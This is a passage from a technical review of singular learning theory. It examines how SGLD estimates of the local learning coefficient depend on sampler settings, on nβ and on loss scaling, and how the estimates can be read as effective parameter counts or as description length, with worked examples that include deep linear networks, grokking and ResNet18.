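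*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) provides test cases with known coefficients. Its algorithm finds the exact local learning coefficient λ of any two-variable polynomial with rational coefficients. It plots each term x^α y^β as the point (α, β) and draws the lower-left boundary of the convex region above and to the right of these points. The diagonal crosses this boundary at a point (δ, δ), and λ = 1/δ if the coordinates are suitable. For u² + v⁴, the boundary runs from (2, 0) to (0, 4), so δ = 4/3 and λ = 3/4. Substituting u = x + y and v = y moves the crossing to δ = 1, which would wrongly give λ = 1. The algorithm detects such cases and changes the coordinates, and the paper proves that finitely many changes are enough.

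The paper's examples are small networks that apply the same 2 × 2 weight matrix L times, raising each output to the power r between applications. The matrix has two free parameters, and the true function is zero. All the exact values that the algorithm found agree with

λ = 3(r − 1) / [4(r^L − 1)]

The authors compared them with SGLD estimates at the origin, using γ = 1 and five chains of 10,000 steps of size 10⁻⁵. These are the results for r = 2:

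| Depth L | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

With r = 2, the origin is an isolated optimum at every depth, so half the codimension is always 1. At depth 5, the true coefficient is about 41 times smaller than that, and no deep linear network is this degenerate.

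The estimates for r = 2 still decrease with depth, as the true coefficients do. At depth 2, the true coefficient is higher for r = 3 (0.188) than for r = 4 (0.150), but the estimate is lower (0.081 compared with 0.093). SGLD also became numerically unstable for the deepest networks with r = 3 and r = 4.

The paper uses the same sampler settings throughout and cautions that SGLD is sensitive to them, so the table does not show how well a carefully tuned sampler would do. The chains were probably too short. At depth 5, the loss rises at least as slowly as the 62nd power of the distance from the origin, so it stays almost flat over a wide region. In 10,000 steps, the added noise spreads each parameter by only about 0.32. If the samples remain where the loss is almost flat, the estimate will be close to zero. A user who doesn't know the exact value might accept such an estimate because the recorded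 loss would look stable.

The exact algorithm was much faster than SGLD on shallow networks. For r = 2 at depths 2 and 3, it took less than a second, while SGLD took about seven minutes. On the largest examples, the exact algorithm did not finish within an hour. It can handle at most two parameters, but the paper suggests using it on larger networks by freezing all but two of the weights. If a suitable polynomial can replace the loss, this would give an exact value for a weight-refined coefficient of the kind that Wang and colleagues estimated for attention heads.

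## What n and the temperature mean in practice (2024 onwards)

In the tests with known coefficients, the researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew n and could set β = 1/log n. For a language model trained on each text only once, or a network trained to satisfy an equation, n has no obvious value. The choice of n determines how small a rise in loss the estimator responds to.

### Only the product counts

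For a given loss function L_n, the localized tempered posterior and the estimate both depend on n and β only through their product, so doubling n and halving β changes neither. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* notes this. It describes n as the sample size in one place and the number of training steps in another, but this does not affect its results.

Multiplying the loss by a constant has the same effect as multiplying nβ by that constant. In regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the negative log likelihood is the squared error divided by 2σ², so the choice of σ also sets the scale of nβ. The deep linear networks had noiseless outputs, so the data did not determine σ. Averaging the squared error over ten outputs instead of summing it has the same effect as dividing nβ by ten.

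None of this changes the learning coefficient, since rescaling a loss leaves its volume exponent unchanged. It can change the estimate.

### The estimate as a slope

Write t = nβ and let

Z(t) = ∫ exp(−t[L_n(w) − L_n(w*)]) exp(−γ‖w − w*‖²/2) dw

Hold γ and L_n fixed. As with Watanabe's F_n(β), differentiating the logarithm gives a mean under the tempered posterior:

d log Z/dt = −(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

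Multiplying by t turns the left side into a derivative with respect to log t, and the right side into minus the estimate. Therefore

λ̂ = −d log Z/d log(nβ)

This is exact at every nβ and doesn't assume large samples. Z(t) is roughly the Gaussian-weighted volume of parameters whose loss is within 1/t of the loss at w*, so the estimate is the slope of log volume against the log of the loss scale 1/t.

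The estimator measures the slope at a scale of λ̂/(nβ), the samples' average rise in loss. This scale is sharply defined when the coefficient is large, because the Gamma law gives the rise a relative spread of 1/√λ. The learning coefficient is the limit of the slope as the scale goes to zero. The measured slope agrees with this limit if the volume follows a single power law at scales up to λ̂/(nβ).

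The loss gap 0.0005w² + w⁴ shows what happens if it does not. Very close to zero, the quadratic term dominates, so λ = 1/2. The two terms are equal at a gap of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and above that the loss is mostly quartic, which corresponds to a slope of 1/4. With β = 1/log n, negligible γ and no sampling noise, the estimator gives these results:

| Examples n | nβ = n/log n | Average rise in loss | Estimate |
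|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 145 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 0.251 |
| 10⁵ | 8,686 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.258 |
| 10⁶ | 72,382 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.272 |
| 10⁹ | 48.3 million | 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.460 |

The estimate is close to half the true coefficient until n is far above a million. A longer chain would not help, because the table already assumes a perfect sampler. Sweeping nβ from 145 to 8,686 would not help either, because the estimate barely changes over that range. A flat sweep is evidence of a power law only at the scales it covers, not at smaller ones. The estimate can also be too high, if the loss is quartic near the minimum and quadratic further out.

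For some purposes 0.258 is the better number, because the quadratic term has little influence on a Bayesian learner until the learner has much more than 10⁵ examples. With 10⁵ examples, even the ordinary posterior (β = 1) spreads mostly over the quartic region, where the slope is 0.275.

### Contexts or tokens

A language model learns from contexts, stretches of text of fixed length, and predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Programs usually report the mean loss per token. Suppose that there are 10⁶ contexts of 1,024 tokens each. The analyst could count contexts or tokens, and could average or add up the losses within a context:

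| What n counts | Loss of one example | nβ relative to the mean loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ contexts | Mean over its tokens | 72,382 |
| 1.024 × 10⁹ tokens | Loss of the token | 49.4 million |
| 10⁶ contexts | Sum over its tokens | 74.1 million |

When the loss is the mean per token, counting tokens instead of contexts multiplies n by 1,024 but nβ by only about 680, because log n also rises from 13.8 to 20.7. For a coefficient of 100, the average increase in loss per token is then 0.000002 instead of 0.0014.

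The probability of a context is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its negative log likelihood is the sum of their losses. If the analyst uses that sum, counting contexts and counting tokens give values of nβ that differ only by a factor of 1.5. Most of the factor of 680 comes from combining the number of contexts with a loss averaged over tokens, which in effect raises each context's likelihood to the power 1/1,024. This makes the resolution coarser for any given amount of text, but for a fixed context length it does not prevent convergence to λ, because β still goes to zero and nβ to infinity.

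Dependence between tokens is a reason to prefer the coarser scale. Watanabe's theory assumes independent examples, which is more plausible for contexts from different documents than for neighbouring tokens. If the model reproduced the true distribution of each token given the earlier ones, the leading noise terms would be uncorrelated even within a context. A real model's errors on a document may well be correlated. Suppose that the noise terms of any two tokens in a context have a correlation of 0.01. The noise variance of the context's total loss is then

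1 + 1,023 × 0.01 ≈ 11.2

times what it would be for independent tokens. With β = 1/20.7, the noise is as strong as it would be for independent tokens at β = 0.54, so the correlation undoes most of the benefit of flattening the posterior. With nβ = 72,382, the corresponding value is 0.0008, and the noise is negligible.

Sampling also takes more steps as nβ rises, because the steepest direction forces a smaller step size and flat directions then settle more slowly. With γ = 1 and a largest curvature of 10, the chain needs at least 2,500 steps when nβ is 1,000, 181,000 steps when nβ is 72,382, and 123 million steps when nβ is 49.4 million.

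Lau and colleagues applied the estimator to a transformer with 3.4 million parameters. They trained it for 50,000 steps on minibatches of 100 contexts, each 1,024 tokens long, for a total of 5 million contexts, or about 5 billion tokens. For the estimate, they set β = 1/log 100, γ = 100 and ε = 0.001, and ran 20 chains of 200 draws on a validation set. The 100 in β equals the minibatch size, but they do not state which n multiplies β.

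If n is also 100, nβ is 22, and a direction needs a curvature of about 4.6 to contribute half its full amount. If n is 5 million, the number of training contexts, nβ is about 1.1 million and the required curvature is 0.00009. The step size suggests that n is small, because at nβ = 1.1 million the chain would diverge in any direction with a curvature above about 0.004. The estimates were stable over ten training runs and were a small fraction of the parameter count. At nβ = 22, most directions would contribute little even if none were exactly flat.

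### Subsets and streams

Researchers often sample on a subset of the training data to save time. The trained weights are not a minimum of the subset's loss, and the resulting error depends on nβ. Take a regular, realizable model with d parameters, trained on N examples, and run the sampler on a fixed subset of M. If γ is negligible, the average estimate is

(d/2) [1 − nβ(1/M − 1/N)]

Suppose the full training set has N = 10⁶ examples and the loss is evaluated on a subset of M = 10⁴. If nβ is set from the full set, at N/log N = 72,382, the estimate is about −6.2 times the correct value. If nβ is set from the subset, at M/log M = 1,086, the estimate is 89 per cent of the correct value. For a separate validation set of M examples, 1/M + 1/N replaces 1/M − 1/N in the formula. In both cases nβ has to be well below M, however many examples the network was trained on.

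A program can also draw new examples at every sampling step, as it can with simulated data or a very large body of text. There is then no fixed L_n, and with small steps the sampler approximates a distribution built from the population loss:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − γ‖w − w*‖²/2)

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* uses the population regret in place of the loss and calls the resulting distribution the annealed posterior, a term from statistical physics. Here n has no meaning separate from the temperature, even in principle, because the definition uses no finite data set.

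The estimator needs fewer assumptions when it uses no data set. With a hard edge around a sufficiently small neighbourhood, the scaled rise in L converges to the learning coefficient whenever nβ goes to infinity. The proof uses only the volume law, so it requires neither a falling β nor relatively finite variance. In the model on a circle, the population loss is constant, so this version returns the correct exponent of 0, whereas the fixed-sample version returned 1/2.

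The drawback is noise in the reference loss L(w*), which now comes from different examples than the average does. If losses on individual examples have a standard deviation of 1 and the analyst uses a million examples to measure L(w*), the resulting error in the estimate has a standard deviation of 72 at nβ = 72,382 and of 1 at nβ = 1,000.

### From a formula to a chosen scale

In 2024, Furman and Lau used β ≈ 1/log n and set n to the actual size of each generated data set. In their comparison of samplers on ReLU networks, nβ therefore ranged from 22 to 8,686. In the deep linear tests, the larger networks had more examples, so the resolution was about eight times finer for them than for the smaller networks.

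*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) kept the form β_0/log n but chose β_0 to make the sampler behave well. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* (2026) set nβ directly to 1,000 instead of deriving it from a sample size. It set γ to 200 and ran five chains of 6,000 steps. Training had used 8,138 batches of 9,600 rollouts, or about 78 million rollouts. If n were 78 million, n/log n would be 4.3 million. For n/log n to equal 1,000, n would have to be about 9,100.

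The settings were chosen to avoid failures in sampling. With a small nβ and weak localization, the chain drifts to policies no better than a generic one. Regret has an upper limit, so it carries little information there, whereas cross-entropy keeps rising as a model gets worse. With a small nβ and strong localization, regret hardly rises above its starting value, and noise dominates the difference. The settings also had to keep the sampler from training the model. These criteria are sensible for getting a usable chain, but they do not show that the scale is small enough to reveal the learning coefficient.

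The scale in these experiments was fairly coarse. The average estimate in the last phase was 329, so the sampled policies had an average regret 0.33 above that of the trained policy. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal, discounted for delay, so regret cannot exceed 1. The estimates still separate the three phases clearly, but they come from a region that includes much worse policies, and a finer scale might give different values.

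In *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, the analyst chooses the data points as well. A physics-informed network represents the solution of a differential equation, and training reduces the square of the residual, which is the amount by which the equation fails to hold at a given point in space and time. The correct residual is zero everywhere, so the analyst can generate any number of examples. For the heat equation in the paper, training drew 32 new points at each of 50,000 steps, or 1.6 million in total. The estimator used 256 fixed random points and β = 1/log 256, so nβ was 46. With n = 1.6 million and β = 1/log n, nβ would have been 112,000.

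The noise level σ was also a free choice, because the residuals have no measurement noise. The author set σ = 1. The likelihood then contains half the squared residual, so the effective nβ for the squared residual itself is 23. The estimates were about 9.5, so the sampled networks had an average squared residual about 0.41 higher than the trained network. One trained network had a squared residual of 0.0000185, about 22,000 times smaller than that increase. A network that always outputs zero would have a squared residual of about 20 on evenly spread points, so the samples satisfy the equation far better than that network but far worse than the trained one.

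Lowering σ from 1 to 0.1 makes the resolution 100 times finer, but the paper reports only slightly higher estimates. The author suggests that models that satisfy the physics more closely are slightly more complex. By the slope identity, the small increase can also mean that the volume follows nearly the same power law over two orders of magnitude in loss. This consistency across scales is better evidence for the value of 9.5 than its stability across random seeds, because repeated runs at one scale cannot show how the slope changes with scale.

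At σ = 0.01, the estimates were often negative, and the author rejected that setting. The effective nβ multiplying the squared residual is then about 231,000. If training stops at a loss 0.00004 above the nearby minimum, that excess is enough to cancel a coefficient of 9.5, so small failures of training show up in the estimate.

The number of points also limits how far nβ can usefully be increased, because with the points fixed, the estimator would eventually measure the coefficient for those points instead of the equation's. If a network fits all 256 points exactly and their residuals respond independently to the weights, the coefficient for those points is 128. The equation imposes conditions at infinitely many points, so its coefficient could be different.

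### Which theorems still apply

The convergence theorems for λ, including the one for regret, still hold when nβ is chosen freely, provided that β goes to zero and nβ goes to infinity as n grows. An analyst can therefore set nβ by hand and still estimate λ, but the tempered mean is then no longer WBIC.

One experiment has a single value of nβ, which fits into infinitely many valid schedules, so no limit theorem can show that 1,000 is large enough for a particular network. If researchers keep nβ at 1,000 while collecting more data, the schedule is not valid, because nβ does not tend to infinity. On a compact neighbourhood where L_n converges uniformly to L, the estimate then converges to the slope for the population loss at nβ = 1,000. This limit is well defined, and keeping nβ fixed has the practical advantage of giving estimates at the same resolution for data sets of different sizes. The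 limit equals λ only if the power law already holds at that scale.

### Heat capacity and learning capacity

Physicists have long studied the same kind of average. Treat the loss as an energy and T = 1/(nβ) as a temperature, and let U(T) be the mean loss of the samples. The estimate is

λ̂ = [U(T) − L_n(w*)]/T

and the heat capacity, the rate at which the mean energy rises with temperature, is

C = dU/dT = (nβ)² Var[L_n(w)]

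The right side is Imai's variance estimator applied to the localized posterior. If the mean loss rises in proportion to T, both λ̂ and C equal λ. Each quadratic direction contributes 1/2 to both, just as the equipartition theorem of classical physics assigns the same average energy to every quadratic term.

Furman and Lau accordingly call λ the low-temperature specific heat, and credit the idea to LaMont and Wiggins's *Correspondence between Thermodynamics and Inference* (2019). Lau and colleagues likewise compare estimating the coefficient to measuring a heat capacity in a molecular simulation. At a finite temperature the two differ. If w* is the lowest point the samples can reach, λ̂ is the average of C over all temperatures from 0 to T. Differentiating gives

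dλ̂/d log(nβ) = λ̂ − C

so a single chain can show how fast the estimate is changing with resolution. For large coefficients this requires many draws, because the variance is noisy. It is also only a local check: for 0.0005w² + w⁴ at nβ = 8,686, λ̂ is 0.258 and C is 0.254, which gives no hint that the estimate eventually rises to 0.5.

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, study a related measure as a function of the number of training examples. Lau and colleagues describe it as a finite-n version of the learning coefficient, and report that it levels off at very small and very large n, with a sharp transition in between. The two-scale loss gives a similar curve, with plateaus near 1/4 and 1/2, but a gradual transition. The comparison is inexact because a sweep of nβ on one trained network changes only the resolution, while adding training examples also changes the loss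 function L_n and possibly the trained weights.

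## Reading the estimate as an effective number of parameters

A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so 2λ is its number of parameters. In singular models, 2λ counts directions in parameter space at some degenerate minima but not at others. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, call 2λ the local effective dimension. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* describes λ as an effective dimensionality up to a constant factor.

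### When 2λ counts directions

Lau and colleagues call a case minimally singular when the minima near w* form a smooth surface and the loss has positive curvature in every direction across it. In suitable coordinates, the loss gap is then a sum of d′ squares, where d′ is the number of directions across the surface. Directions along the surface add nothing to the gap, so 2λ = d′.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) gives the example of the network f(x) = W_2W_1x, which has d inputs, d outputs and r hidden units, and therefore 2dr weights. For any invertible r × r matrix G, replacing W_1 by GW_1 and W_2 by W_2G⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged, which accounts for r² flat directions. When the true map also has rank r, 2λ = 2dr − r² = r(2d − r). With d = 100 and r = 10, the network has 2000 weights and 2λ = 1900.

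In general, 2λ lies between two counts:

rank of the Hessian at w* ≤ 2λ(w*) ≤ codimension of the optimal set

The codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the optimal set near w*. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* mentions the lower bound on 2λ, which is the number of positive curvatures. The bound holds because suitable coordinates split the loss gap into one square for each positive curvature plus a function of the remaining coordinates. Each square contributes 1/2 to λ, and the remaining function cannot contribute a negative amount. At a minimally singular point, the number of positive curvatures equals the codimension, so 2λ equals both.

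For the loss r⁸ in the plane, where r is the distance from the origin, the Hessian's rank and the codimension of the set of minima differ as much as they can. The Hessian at the origin is zero, so its rank is 0. The origin is an isolated minimum, so the codimension is 2. Yet λ is 1/4, as in the two-region model, so 2λ = 1/2, which can't be a number of directions. The loss rises in every direction, but so slowly that the low-loss area shrinks at the rate a quadratic loss would give in half a dimension. Lau and colleagues therefore drop the term "effective dimension" for general singular models and use "degeneracy" instead.

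### What λ predicts for a Bayesian learner

The coefficient also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data when it averages p(x|w) over the ordinary posterior (β = 1). In the realizable case, its expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by about λ/n. For a regular model with d parameters, this excess is d/(2n), so a singular model has about the same excess loss as a regular model with 2λ parameters, although 2λ need not be a whole number.

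If no parameter reproduces the true distribution, the excess over L(w_0) is still about λ/n under relatively finite variance, but L(w_0) includes an error that more data cannot remove. Without relatively finite variance, the excess can shrink more slowly, as in Watanabe's example, where it is of order n^(−2/3).

Lau and colleagues adapt the result to a posterior confined near a local minimum w*. The expected loss on new data is then

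L(w*) + λ(w*)/n + o(1/n)

The coefficient alone does not determine test error, which also depends on L(w*). With n = 50,000, a coefficient lower by 100 reduces the loss by only 0.002, and a slightly higher L(w*) can cancel that reduction.

The prediction also depends on averaging over the posterior. A single draw from the posterior has an expected excess of (λ + ν)/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation. For the Gaussian model that assumes a variance of 1 when the data have variance 4, λ is 1/2 and ν is 2, so a single draw has five times the expected excess of the averaged prediction.

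A trained network is neither an average over the posterior nor a draw from it, so its expected excess can differ from that of the Bayesian prediction. In the model y = w_1w_2²x plus noise with a true slope of zero, λ = 1/4 and the Bayesian prediction has an expected excess of about 1/(4n). Minimizing the training loss gives the least-squares slope, whose expected excess is 1/(2n), twice as large. Every minimizer of the training loss gives this slope, so the expected excess doesn't depend on which one an optimizer finds.

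No theorem of this kind covers stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Cullen and colleagues cite work that approximates SGD with a constant step size by a tempered posterior, but they describe the full connection between posterior concentration and SGD as an open problem. A low coefficient at trained weights may well go with good test performance, but experiments have to show that it does.

### Estimates for image classifiers

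In the 2023 experiment on handwritten digits, Lau and colleagues trained the network 80 times with SGD and 80 times with entropy-SGD. The estimates λ̂ varied little between runs and were about 1000 for both optimizers, although lower for entropy-SGD. Taken literally, the effective number of parameters, 2λ̂, is about 2000, or one for every 930 of the network's 1,863,690 parameters.

The other weights are not necessarily redundant. With nβ = 5454 and such short chains, a direction needs a curvature of about 0.04 to contribute half its full amount by the end of the chain. The 2023 algorithm also averaged over the whole chain, including the early steps before the samples had spread out. Both effects lower the estimate. Exact symmetries explain little of the difference between 2000 and 1.86 million. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing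 its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the function unchanged, but with 2048 hidden units this accounts for only 2048 flat directions.

The experiments with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 asked whether the estimate responds to training choices that are known to affect test accuracy. Lau and colleagues varied one setting at a time:

| Setting varied | Range | Held fixed | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
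| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1024 | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

They repeated each configuration with five random seeds. For each set of experiments, they chose the sampler settings in one calibration run and used them for every network and checkpoint. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum lowered the estimates and were also associated with higher test accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites this work as showing that the coefficient can capture differences in complexity between models with similar training losses.

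Growth in the convolution weights is another possible explanation, and common sampler settings do not exclude it. ResNet18 uses batch normalization, which rescales the activations after each convolution. Multiplying a convolution's weights by a constant therefore has almost no effect on the output, but doubling the weights divides their curvatures by four. Because the loss doesn't depend on the length of these weights, its gradient is perpendicular to them, and every plain gradient step makes them longer. Large learning rates and noisy gradients make them grow faster.

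Weights with a larger norm can lower λ̂ without changing λ, by reducing curvature. With the chains used in the learning-rate experiment, and ignoring minibatch noise, a direction of curvature 1 contributes 0.47 to λ̂ by the end of the chain, while a direction of curvature 0.25 contributes 0.25. This effect could explain some or all of the trends in the estimates. Comparing the networks' weight norms, or scaling the sampler's steps to those norms, would test this.

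### Grokking

Cullen and colleagues apply the estimator to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on held-out data only much later. Their task is addition modulo a prime p. They encode each of the inputs a and b as a vector with a single 1. The network has a layer of K hidden units that square their inputs, followed by a linear output layer.

In the main experiment, with p = 53, K = 1024 and 100 random seeds, the average estimate rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy climbed sharply. Training accuracy hardly changed during this time. The estimates used only training data, but they showed a change that training accuracy did not.

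Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall in the estimate as a move from a complex, memorizing solution to a simpler, generalizing one. They also found that the trace of the Hessian peaked and fell with the estimate during the transition, but then rose while the estimate kept falling. A uniform flattening of the loss would have lowered both. The later divergence is consistent with a network in which fewer directions affect the loss, but some of those that do have become steeper.

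The formulas that Cullen and colleagues derive for λ support this account less well. For the generalizing solution they predict

2λ = K(3p − 1)

because each hidden unit has 2p input weights and p output weights, and one direction only rescales the unit. The final estimates did grow linearly with p and K. That supports the scaling but not the absolute values, since an estimator that captured a fixed fraction of the directions would show linear growth too.

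For these inputs, the formula also overcounts. A hidden unit receives the sum of one weight for a and one for b, so adding a constant to all its a-weights and subtracting it from all its b-weights does not change the network's output. This gives each unit a second flat direction. At a zero-loss solution, the squared error cannot have more directions of positive curvature than there are output values. With p = 53 and K = 1024, the formula gives 161,792, but the entire addition table has only 148,877 output values.

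The formulas also do not predict that λ falls between the memorizing solution and the generalizing one. They give at most pK/2, or 27,136, for the memorizing solution and 80,896 for the generalizing one. The memorizing formula treats the input weights as frozen, so it describes a model with fewer parameters. Cullen and colleagues note that a generalizing solution with fewer distinct hidden units would have a lower coefficient, but the formula does not determine how many units a trained network uses.

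### Which values can be compared

A difference between two estimates is evidence of a difference in degeneracy only if both were measured the same way. The networks should have the same architecture, and the sampler should vary the same weights. The data distribution and the loss should also match, including whether the loss is summed or averaged over outputs. Both measurements need the same nβ and γ, because these set the scale at which the estimator measures the loss. They also need the same sampler, step size, chain length and burn-in. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), for example, lists n, β and γ as hyperparameters and uses preconditioned SGLD for transformers, so its values are not on the same scale as those from ordinary SGLD with other settings.

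Estimates made with matching settings are still not always comparable, because the effects of the Gaussian term and the step size depend on how the weights are scaled. For example, the linear network f(x) = abx with loss gap (ab − 1)² computes the same function at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), and λ = 1/2 at both points. With nβ = 22 and γ = 100, however, the estimate is about 0.23 at (1, 1) and 0.49 at (10, 0.1).

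Lau and colleagues tested this kind of rescaling on small ReLU networks, using factors spanning eight orders of magnitude on two adjacent layers. The estimates stayed the same within statistical error. However, they set the sampler's step size for each layer by hand to compensate for the rescaling. They say a practical version would have to learn these step sizes from the loss.

A ranking is more convincing if it holds when γ, nβ and chain length change. The order of SGD and entropy-SGD mostly held when Lau and colleagues varied γ and chain length. The absolute values remain uncalibrated even when the ranking is stable, because nobody knows the true coefficient of a ResNet or a transformer trained on real data. Good results on deep linear networks do not provide a correction factor, since the error depends on the curvatures and degeneracy of the particular minimum.

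### Upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer

Recent algebraic results provide a partial check for some nonlinear networks. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, studies networks with N inputs, H hidden units, M outputs and no biases. The true function needs only H* hidden units, the output noise is Gaussian, and the activation function is analytic and zero at zero. The paper gives an upper bound on the local learning coefficient at a specific point, where H* units reproduce the true function and all weights of the redundant units are zero.

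Kurumadani explains the formula as a shopping problem. The H* necessary units contribute all their (M + N)H* weights to the bound on 2λ. The redundant units add the number of items, including fractions, that a customer can buy under these rules:

- the budget is N(H − H*), the number of redundant input weights;
- the customer wants at most M(H − H*) items, the number of redundant output weights;
- the prices are the orders m of the non-zero terms in the activation function's Taylor series;
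- at price m there are M times as many items as there are monomials of degree m in N variables, and the customer buys the cheapest first.

For tanh, the item sizes are 1, 3, 5 and so on. For the tanh network with one input, one output and two redundant units, the total size limit is 2. This fits the single item of size 1 and a third of an item of size 3, so 2λ ≤ 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. The exact value, λ = 2/3, attains this bound.

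A larger tanh network with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and 100 hidden units, of which the true function needs 5, has 2000 weights. The necessary units contribute 100 to the bound. The redundant units have a total of 950 to allocate, which covers 100 items that take 1 each and 283.3 items that take 3 each, so they contribute 383.3. Hence 2λ ≤ 483.3, which is less than a quarter of the number of weights.

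Researchers could generate data from such a network and run the estimator at the point where the bound applies. An estimate well above the bound would reveal an error, such as a step size that is too large. The test would miss estimates that are too low, which short chains and strong localization both cause.

The bound also holds for the global coefficient, but it can fail for the local coefficient at other minima. In the small tanh network, λ is 1 at some optimal weights even though the bound at the origin is 2/3. If a trained network's estimate exceeds the bound, the network may therefore just have reached a less degenerate minimum. The formula does not cover ReLU networks or networks with several hidden layers, so we cannot use it to check the estimates for the digit classifier or ResNet18.

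Even where it applies, the bound can be loose. For a linear network with d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs whose true map is zero, Kurumadani's bound is λ ≤ d²/2, while the exact coefficient is 3d²/8 when d is even. An estimate could therefore be a third too high and still satisfy the bound.

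## Reading the estimate as description length

We can also interpret λ, without counting parameters, as the number of extra bits needed to state the weights more precisely.

### Bits from volume

Suppose that a sender wants to tell a receiver which part of a neighbourhood contains the good parameters. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the region under consideration, so singling out a region that holds a fraction V of the neighbourhood takes −log₂V bits. Lau and colleagues combine this with the volume law. If V(ε) = cε^λ, the cost in bits is

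λ log₂(1/ε) − log₂ c

and halving ε adds λ bits.

On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the disc where the gap w_1² + w_2² is at most ε fills a fraction πε/4 of the area, and the cross where the gap w_1²w_2⁴ is at most ε fills a fraction 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2).

| Tolerance ε | Bits for the disc (λ = 1) | Bits for the cross (λ = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| 10⁻³ | 10.3 | 1.6 |
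| 10⁻⁴ | 13.6 | 2.4 |

Halving the tolerance again, from 10⁻⁴, takes 1 more bit for the disc and 0.24 more bits for the cross. A quarter of a bit makes sense as a share of a longer message, since refining four independent parameters of this kind takes about one bit in total.

### From flat minima to two-part codes

The idea is older than the LLC. In *Flat Minima* (1997), Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that a network in a wide, flat region of the loss is simple because low-precision weights are enough to specify it. They relied on the minimum description length (MDL) principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978, and *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) surveys it.

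In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a parameter and then the data, encoded using the distribution at that parameter. An outcome of probability p takes −log p nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits. Greater precision makes the first part longer and the second part shorter. Ignoring constants, a tolerance of ε in loss requires λ log(1/ε) nats for the parameter and nε extra nats for the data. The total is smallest at ε = λ/n, which is also the average rise in loss under the ordinary posterior according to the Gamma law. For large n, the parameter's description length is therefore λ log n nats to leading order, and doubling the data adds λ bits to it.

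In a regular model, a grid with spacing proportional to 1/√n in each coordinate achieves this. Specifying a grid point takes ½ log n nats per parameter, or (d/2) log n in total. In a singular model, a rectangular grid wastes bits because many grid points describe almost the same distribution. In 2023, Hoogland and van Wingerden still described extending MDL to singular models as an open problem.

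Urdshals, Lau and colleagues proposed a solution in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They prove that a two-part code exists whose excess length, compared with a code based on the true distribution q, is

λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_P(1)

The code works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, such that every distribution in the model is within a Kullback-Leibler divergence of ε from some entry.
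2. They give each entry a code word of length −log V, where V is the fraction of parameter space whose distributions are close to that entry.
3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best, transmits the code word of the nearest entry, and encodes the data with that entry.

With ε proportional to 1/n, the rounding adds a bounded number of nats, so the code word is the only part of the excess that grows with n. Distributions that many parameters produce get short code words. These lengths form a valid code only if the fractions V add up to at most 1, but the regions around neighbouring entries can overlap, so the sum can exceed 1. Urdshals and colleagues treat the lengths as approximate and say that spacing the entries carefully can make the error small.

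The theorem assumes independent examples, a realizable truth, a compact parameter space and an analytic loss. It also assumes finitely many possible outcomes, each with probability above some fixed positive bound under every distribution in the model. The paper calls the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, and suggests treating each context-length chunk of text as one example. The λ in the theorem is the global learning coefficient, not the local one.

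### What the coefficient leaves out

λ gives the cost of additional precision, but the total cost also depends on the constant c. Compare two minima in a space of 20 weights, each between −1 and 1. Minimum A has ten directions of curvature 10,000 and ten exactly flat ones, so λ = 5. Minimum B has twenty directions of curvature 1, so λ = 10. The exact volumes give these costs:

| Tolerance ε | Bits for A (λ = 5) | Bits for B (λ = 10) |
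|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 103 | 82 |
| 10⁻³ | 120 | 115 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 137 | 148 |

A has half the coefficient of B but needs more bits at tolerances above about 0.0005. With a perfect sampler and weak localization, λ̂ would be 5 for A and 10 for B, whatever the tolerance of interest. λ̂ does not include the curvature, which also affects the total length.

The constant grows with the number of directions. For a minimum with 2000 directions of curvature 1, λ is 1000. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the leading term is about 13,300 bits, and the constant adds about 7,900 more. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT is singular learning theory) raises the same concern in general terms, noting that in high dimensions the asymptotic formula can have very large errors at finite data.

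A multiplicity above 1 shortens the description. For the gap w_1²w_2², where λ = 1/2 and m = 2, the leading term at tolerance ε = 10⁻⁴ is 6.6 bits, but describing the low-loss region takes 4.2 bits. Halving the tolerance adds 0.41 bits, compared with 0.5 from the leading term alone.

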